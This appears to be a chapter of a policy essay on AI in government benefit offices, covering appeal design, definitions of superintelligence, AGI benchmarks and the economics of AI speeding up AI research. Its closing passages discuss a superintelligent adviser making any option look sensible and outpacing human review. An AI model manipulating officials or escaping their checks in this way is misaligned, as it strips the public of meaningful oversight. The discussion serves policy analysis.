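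Many laws that allow automated decisions rely on people asking for a review afterwards. Green objects that this puts the burden on people after the harm has happened, as Robodebt did, and that many lack the means or the knowledge to ask. Even in a system run honestly, most errors can go uncorrected. If a system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, one tenant in ten asks for a review, and reviewers correct half of those cases, 50 tenants get what they are owed and 950 do not. A low number of appeals may therefore mean either that decisions are good or that people have given up.

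An office can take over some of that burden. It can review a random sample of refusals whether or not anyone complains, and keep paying while it investigates a disputed reduction. When an appeal shows that the system has misapplied a rule, the office can search its records for everyone affected and correct their awards without waiting for them to ask.

The person who hears the appeal also needs some independence from the system. If she opens the file and sees its recommendation first, she is open to the same bias as the officer who made the original decision. She could instead read the documents and reach her own view before looking at the recommendation. This takes longer, but the office would do it only for the small number of tenants who appeal, and managers could use her disagreements with the system to decide where to look for other mistakes.

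## What superintelligence means and how large the gap is

An officer who hears an appeal can correct a system's mistake only if she can recognise it. She can easily recognise a wage recorded in the wrong month, however capable the system that recorded it. But if a system greatly exceeded her in law, economics and every other field, she often couldn't tell its mistakes from its insights, and her review would protect nobody. How close public bodies will come to that situation by 2030 depends partly on what counts as superintelligence.

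### Definitions from 1965 to 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

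In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguishes three forms. Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. For example, a mind running ten thousand times faster could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals such as chimpanzees, which could not understand a legal contract even with more time.

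*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance and generality separately. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system matches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" system matches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Only a system that is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks counts as superintelligence. Morris and her co-authors treat autonomy as a separate choice, so an office could use even a superhuman system only for advice.

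Hobbs and colleagues add two speculative variants to the OECD's "progress accelerates" scenario. In the artificial general intelligence (AGI) variant, AI scores 5, or roughly human level, on all nine of the OECD's indicators, including the two physical ones that stay at 4 in the main scenario. In the superintelligence variant, AI scores 5 on the physical indicators and above 5 on the other seven. The scale ends at 5, so a higher score means that a system is better than people but doesn't measure by how much. Some of the experts the OECD consulted thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

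All these definitions require superhuman performance across a wide range of tasks. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but does not qualify, because it only plays chess. Even superhuman ability in mathematics, chess and programming together would not cover most of an official's work. Some tasks also leave no room for superhuman accuracy. If an officer has calculated an award correctly, a machine can only calculate it faster.

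### An agency of 100,000 copies

The definitions diverge widely in hard cases. Suppose a national benefits agency replaces its staff with 100,000 copies of one AI system. Each copy performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in every kind of desk work, thinks fifty times faster than a person and works 168 hours a week instead of 40, so together the copies do the work of about 21 million officials.

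| Definition | Is the agency superintelligent? |
|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No, because the cleverest people still surpass every copy in their own fields |
| Bostrom's speed form | Yes, if fifty times counts as "much faster" |
| Bostrom's collective form | Probably, if the copies can coordinate |
| Bostrom's quality form | No |
| *Levels of AGI* | No, since each copy is an "Expert", two levels below "Superhuman" |
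| OECD variant | Arguably, because it allows for superiority in speed and scale as well as in kind |

The agency could clear any backlog in days, but on a single difficult question it might do little better than one good official. Suppose every copy estimates how much water a town will need in 2045. If σ is the typical error of one estimate and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, the typical error of the average of n estimates is

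σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging 100,000 estimates reduces the error by only about 11%. With 100,000 human experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is about 55%. Copies could do better by dividing the problem, collecting different evidence and criticising one another's work. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Google researchers expect gains from this kind of collaboration to matter more than a single mind improving itself, because earlier leaps in human intelligence were also social.

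The agency would be difficult to supervise however one classified it. A claim that takes an officer fifty minutes would take a copy one minute, so the agency could decide six million claims an hour. A tribunal that hears a few hundred appeals a week could not keep up, even if its judges understood every decision.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would probably see this as support for their doubts about the concept. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that intelligence is not well defined, least of all as a single scale from animals through people to machines. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically little different from those of ten thousand years ago, but their tools and knowledge let them alter the climate, so in a sense they are already superintelligent by comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society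 should focus on how much power it gives AI systems.

The hard case suggests that power and speed can cause trouble without superior judgement. But the argument against a single scale does not rule out every definition of superintelligence. Morris and her co-authors compare systems with people task by task, and a system that outperformed everyone at nearly all tasks would be superintelligent in a clear sense, even if intelligence had no unit of measurement. It remains unclear how to classify a system that is far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, which fairly describes the best systems of late 2026.

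### Measuring the distance to AGI

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises Marcus for judging AGI by a list of ten feats, several of which look more like superintelligence.

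Marcus had helped write a more useful standard, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It draws on a well-established psychological theory that divides human cognition into broad abilities, adapts the tests psychologists use for people, and weights ten abilities equally in the total score.

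| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These are the latest published scores. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only these two models, so the total for a model such as GPT-6 Astra is unknown. It is probably well above 57%, given how much newer models have improved at reasoning. But the rise from 27% to 57% can't be extended to predict a date for 100%, because the easier points were gained first.

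The total also hides weaknesses. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system with a 90% score for speed gets nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses stricter averages, including the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. On four kinds of working memory, GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50. The ordinary average of these scores is about 44, while the paper's geometric mean is about 2. A strict average rightly penalises a missing ability, but a single zero can lower it so much that years of real progress barely show.

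An office would want the separate scores in any case. According to the same paper, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for avoiding invented facts, a result that can't be seen from the combined 4% score for memory retrieval. Whether a model invents facts matters far more to a tenant than how well it processes audio.

### Learning on the job

Both models score zero on long-term memory storage because their weights stop changing when training ends. A model can use the text in its context window, which is the amount it can take into account at one time, but loses that text when the conversation ends. A new housing officer remembers in June a mistake she made in March, whereas a model repeats the mistake unless somebody retrains it or adds a reminder to its context window.

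Developers get around this by letting the model write notes and search them later. Reynolds calls this faking persistence, but it works well enough for many purposes. A note that a certain employer always pays late will help with the next payslip from that employer. Notes work less well for skills that nobody can put into words, such as sensing that a document has been altered, and the right note can be hard to find in a file of 50,000. The OECD's experts considered memory and learning a key weakness and did not know whether larger context windows and databases would fix it.

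A public body may not want this gap to close completely. If a system's weights changed with every case, the version that decided a claim on Friday would differ from the one that passed its tests on Monday, and two tenants in the same position might get different awards. Notes are easier to control because an officer can read, correct or delete them, including any that would lead the system to treat a whole nationality as suspicious.

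### Unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with something new. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. Astra can then build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number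 came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features had already tripled an earlier model's scores.

The lower score allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score shows what a customer gets from the model and its software together. Much of the gap evidently comes from differences in how well Astra can keep track of its earlier work, so it is better at unfamiliar problems than 62.7% suggests, as long as the software around it preserves its earlier reasoning.

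Astra also learned quickly: in the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, so this is strong evidence against the view that deep learning systems can deal only with what they have seen before.

Astra's performance in the games is weaker evidence about government, because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal. When a flood destroys the rent register, nobody can replay the week to find out which response works, and people will argue afterwards about what the goal should have been. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

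### Long projects, judgement and physical work

There is little evidence on whether AI can complete projects that take a person weeks. METR's tests cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best agent in the freelance test completed about one project in six. The OECD's experts expected open-ended, interactive work to remain hard because errors compound, the system has to learn as it goes, and much of what it needs to know is not written down. An agency moving a million claims to a new benefit would face all three difficulties within a month.

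Superintelligent judgement would be hard to verify. When an AI system proves a theorem, a proof checker can confirm the result. If officials disagree with its unusual advice on whether to forgive a tenant's debt, the system may be wiser than they are, or it may be wrong. Agreement with experts can show that AI has reached their level, but not that it has surpassed them. A claim of superintelligence in this area would have to rest on outcomes observed later, such as fewer evictions in a controlled trial.

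AI is likely to lag at physical work too. The OECD's experts expected slow progress in robotics because data are scarce and real environments vary widely. Whether this delays AGI depends on the definition. The OECD's AGI variant requires human-level physical skill, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure only cognitive ability. A housing office has only a few physical tasks, such as inspecting a damp flat, and a person with a phone can supply the pictures.

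A public body should therefore worry most about invented facts and judgement that cannot be tested. Good records can partly replace memory, and staff can do the physical work. The office does not need to wait for AGI to do any of this. A score of 100% would not settle whether to use a system, because even a well-educated adult is not fit to decide claims without knowing housing law.

### AI that builds better AI

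If AI keeps improving at the pace of recent years, superintelligence by 2030 would surprise most forecasters. The main argument for expecting it anyway is that progress will speed up. For that to close the gap in time, AI must take over most AI research, the resulting speed-up must outweigh diminishing returns and a shortage of chips, the gains must spread from research to everything else, and all this must happen in about four years. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would give the whole argument a 24% chance.

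GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argues that fully automating AI research and development might fit years of progress into months. Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote it in September 2026 with many co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but developers can run many copies of an AI system at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These would build better successors, which would work faster still. The paper cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It also cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely do research tasks that would take staff days.

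Other company figures support the same conclusion. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding agent. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

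All these figures come from companies that sell AI, and none measures how much faster research goes. Code is only part of research, and spending measures cost rather than progress. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74) if people still had to do the other 74% one step after another. Automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, but most of the gain comes near the end, when only the hardest tasks are left to automate.

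Those tasks may also differ in kind. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The robot clears them quickly, which looks impressive, but the rest of the harvest depends on whether it can reach higher. METR tested a similar idea using a contest in which people race to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. Six AI models started from a late, highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions, The Decoder reports.

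### Diminishing returns and scarce chips

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback has to be. Better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The model measures each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output grows when an input grows by 1%. With the number of researchers and chips held constant, progress keeps accelerating only if

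s + r · c > 1.

The parameter s measures how existing algorithmic efficiency affects the rate of further improvement, r measures how AI capability affects that rate, and c measures how efficiency affects capability. If s and r are both 0.5 and c is 0.6, then s + rc is 0.8, so each round of improvement adds proportionally less than the last and the boost fades. If better agents raise r to 1, the sum becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself. In ordinary industries, where new ideas become harder to find, s alone is well below 1.

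Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI performance on many tests, must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. On this estimate, the feedback loop was too weak to sustain the acceleration in September 2026, but it was getting stronger.

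The calibration is rough, and two of the paper's authors call it a loose first draft. In METR (2026), they add that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. This is consistent with a strengthening loop, but it does not show that the loop could keep going without continually adding chips and staff.

Chips may be the tightest constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing those chips would spend much of their time waiting for results, and they would need chips to run on too. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help, but nobody has established how far it could replace experiments.

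Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even making that stage free would at most halve the total cost. AI is likely to help most where a program can easily check the result, as when it tunes software to run faster on a given chip, but such improvements are often limited. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

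*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) considers how long each cycle of AI improving AI would take. If every new generation needed six months of training and testing, about seven would fit between the end of 2026 and mid-2030. Even if each one doubled the speed of research, research would become 2⁷, or 128, times faster, which is not an explosion in the mathematical sense, where capability becomes infinite at a definite date. That would require the time per generation to shrink towards zero, for example from six months to three, then to six weeks and so on, so that infinitely many generations fit into one year. The time needed for training runs and building chip factories makes this hard to imagine. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, and a 128-fold speedup would be enough to overwhelm a regulator.

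The equations show that an intelligence explosion might not follow from a machine able to design better machines, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. The signatories of the September paper also accept this, and they name hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent an explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They ask governments to prepare because an explosion is a serious possibility, which is much easier to defend than a prediction that one will happen.

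### From better algorithms to better decisions

AI could become superhuman at AI research and still be mediocre at deciding housing benefit claims. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep speeding up its own development. Since algorithms are easier to test than judgement, AI might improve rapidly at research while improving at its old pace in other work. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google, where agents managed much shorter tasks than the forecasts implied, suggest that the two kinds of capability had already begun to diverge.

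The best reply is that automated researchers could work on the missing abilities directly. If millions of them looked for ways to learn from a few examples or remember lessons across cases, any solution they found would help with almost everything. The OECD's superintelligence variant would probably need such solutions, since it assumes much more efficient use of data and computation. But some problems would still require information from the world. Research on algorithms cannot reveal, for example, how tenants would respond to a rule that no government has tried.

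There is also little time before 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton, who signed the September paper, told an interviewer in June that AI would match Einstein "maybe not in the next few years" but probably within twenty years. A deliberate slowdown like the one Dario Amodei has called for would add to the delay. Companies may also keep their best systems for their own research, so a ministry could still be using a much weaker system in the year superintelligence first exists.

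The evidence of late 2026 best supports the first step of the argument, that AI is taking over a growing share of AI research, though the size of that share is uncertain. The case for a self-sustaining speed-up depends on a number that was about three-fifths of the required value, and hardly anyone has tested whether the gains would spread to judgement. Superintelligence by 2030 is therefore possible but unlikely. An accelerating loop could change that assessment within a year, so governments have reason to want regular figures on how much research AI is doing.

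### What superintelligence would add to public decisions

A superintelligent adviser could greatly help the water authority with its disputed reservoir. It might notice a cheap way to store water underground that no engineer had considered, find the one trial that would show whether higher charges work, and discover that two regulations together make repairing pipes unprofitable. In the benefits office, it could read all of housing law and propose a simpler set of rules that gives nearly every tenant the same award as now.

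A superintelligence would still lack facts that nobody has recorded, so it could not tell which of several tenants with identical files will be evicted. It could predict better with more information, such as phone records or conversations at home, and it would probably know exactly which details to ask for. Privacy law would then limit its accuracy more than its intelligence would, and a society might reasonably prefer worse predictions to that much surveillance.

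Superior intelligence also would not give a system authority over anyone or settle how much the homes in the valley are worth. Those remain political choices, however good the analysis is.

A superintelligent adviser could make it harder for people to keep control of such choices, because it could understand people better than they understand themselves and make almost any option look sensible. A minister who cannot follow its argument for flooding the valley would have to take its word for it. She could ask it to base its case on predictions she can check, such as how much water the first fifty repaired pipes will save by next summer, and ask a separate system to argue the other side. Both would take time, and a faster machine could not shorten the wait for the summer's results.
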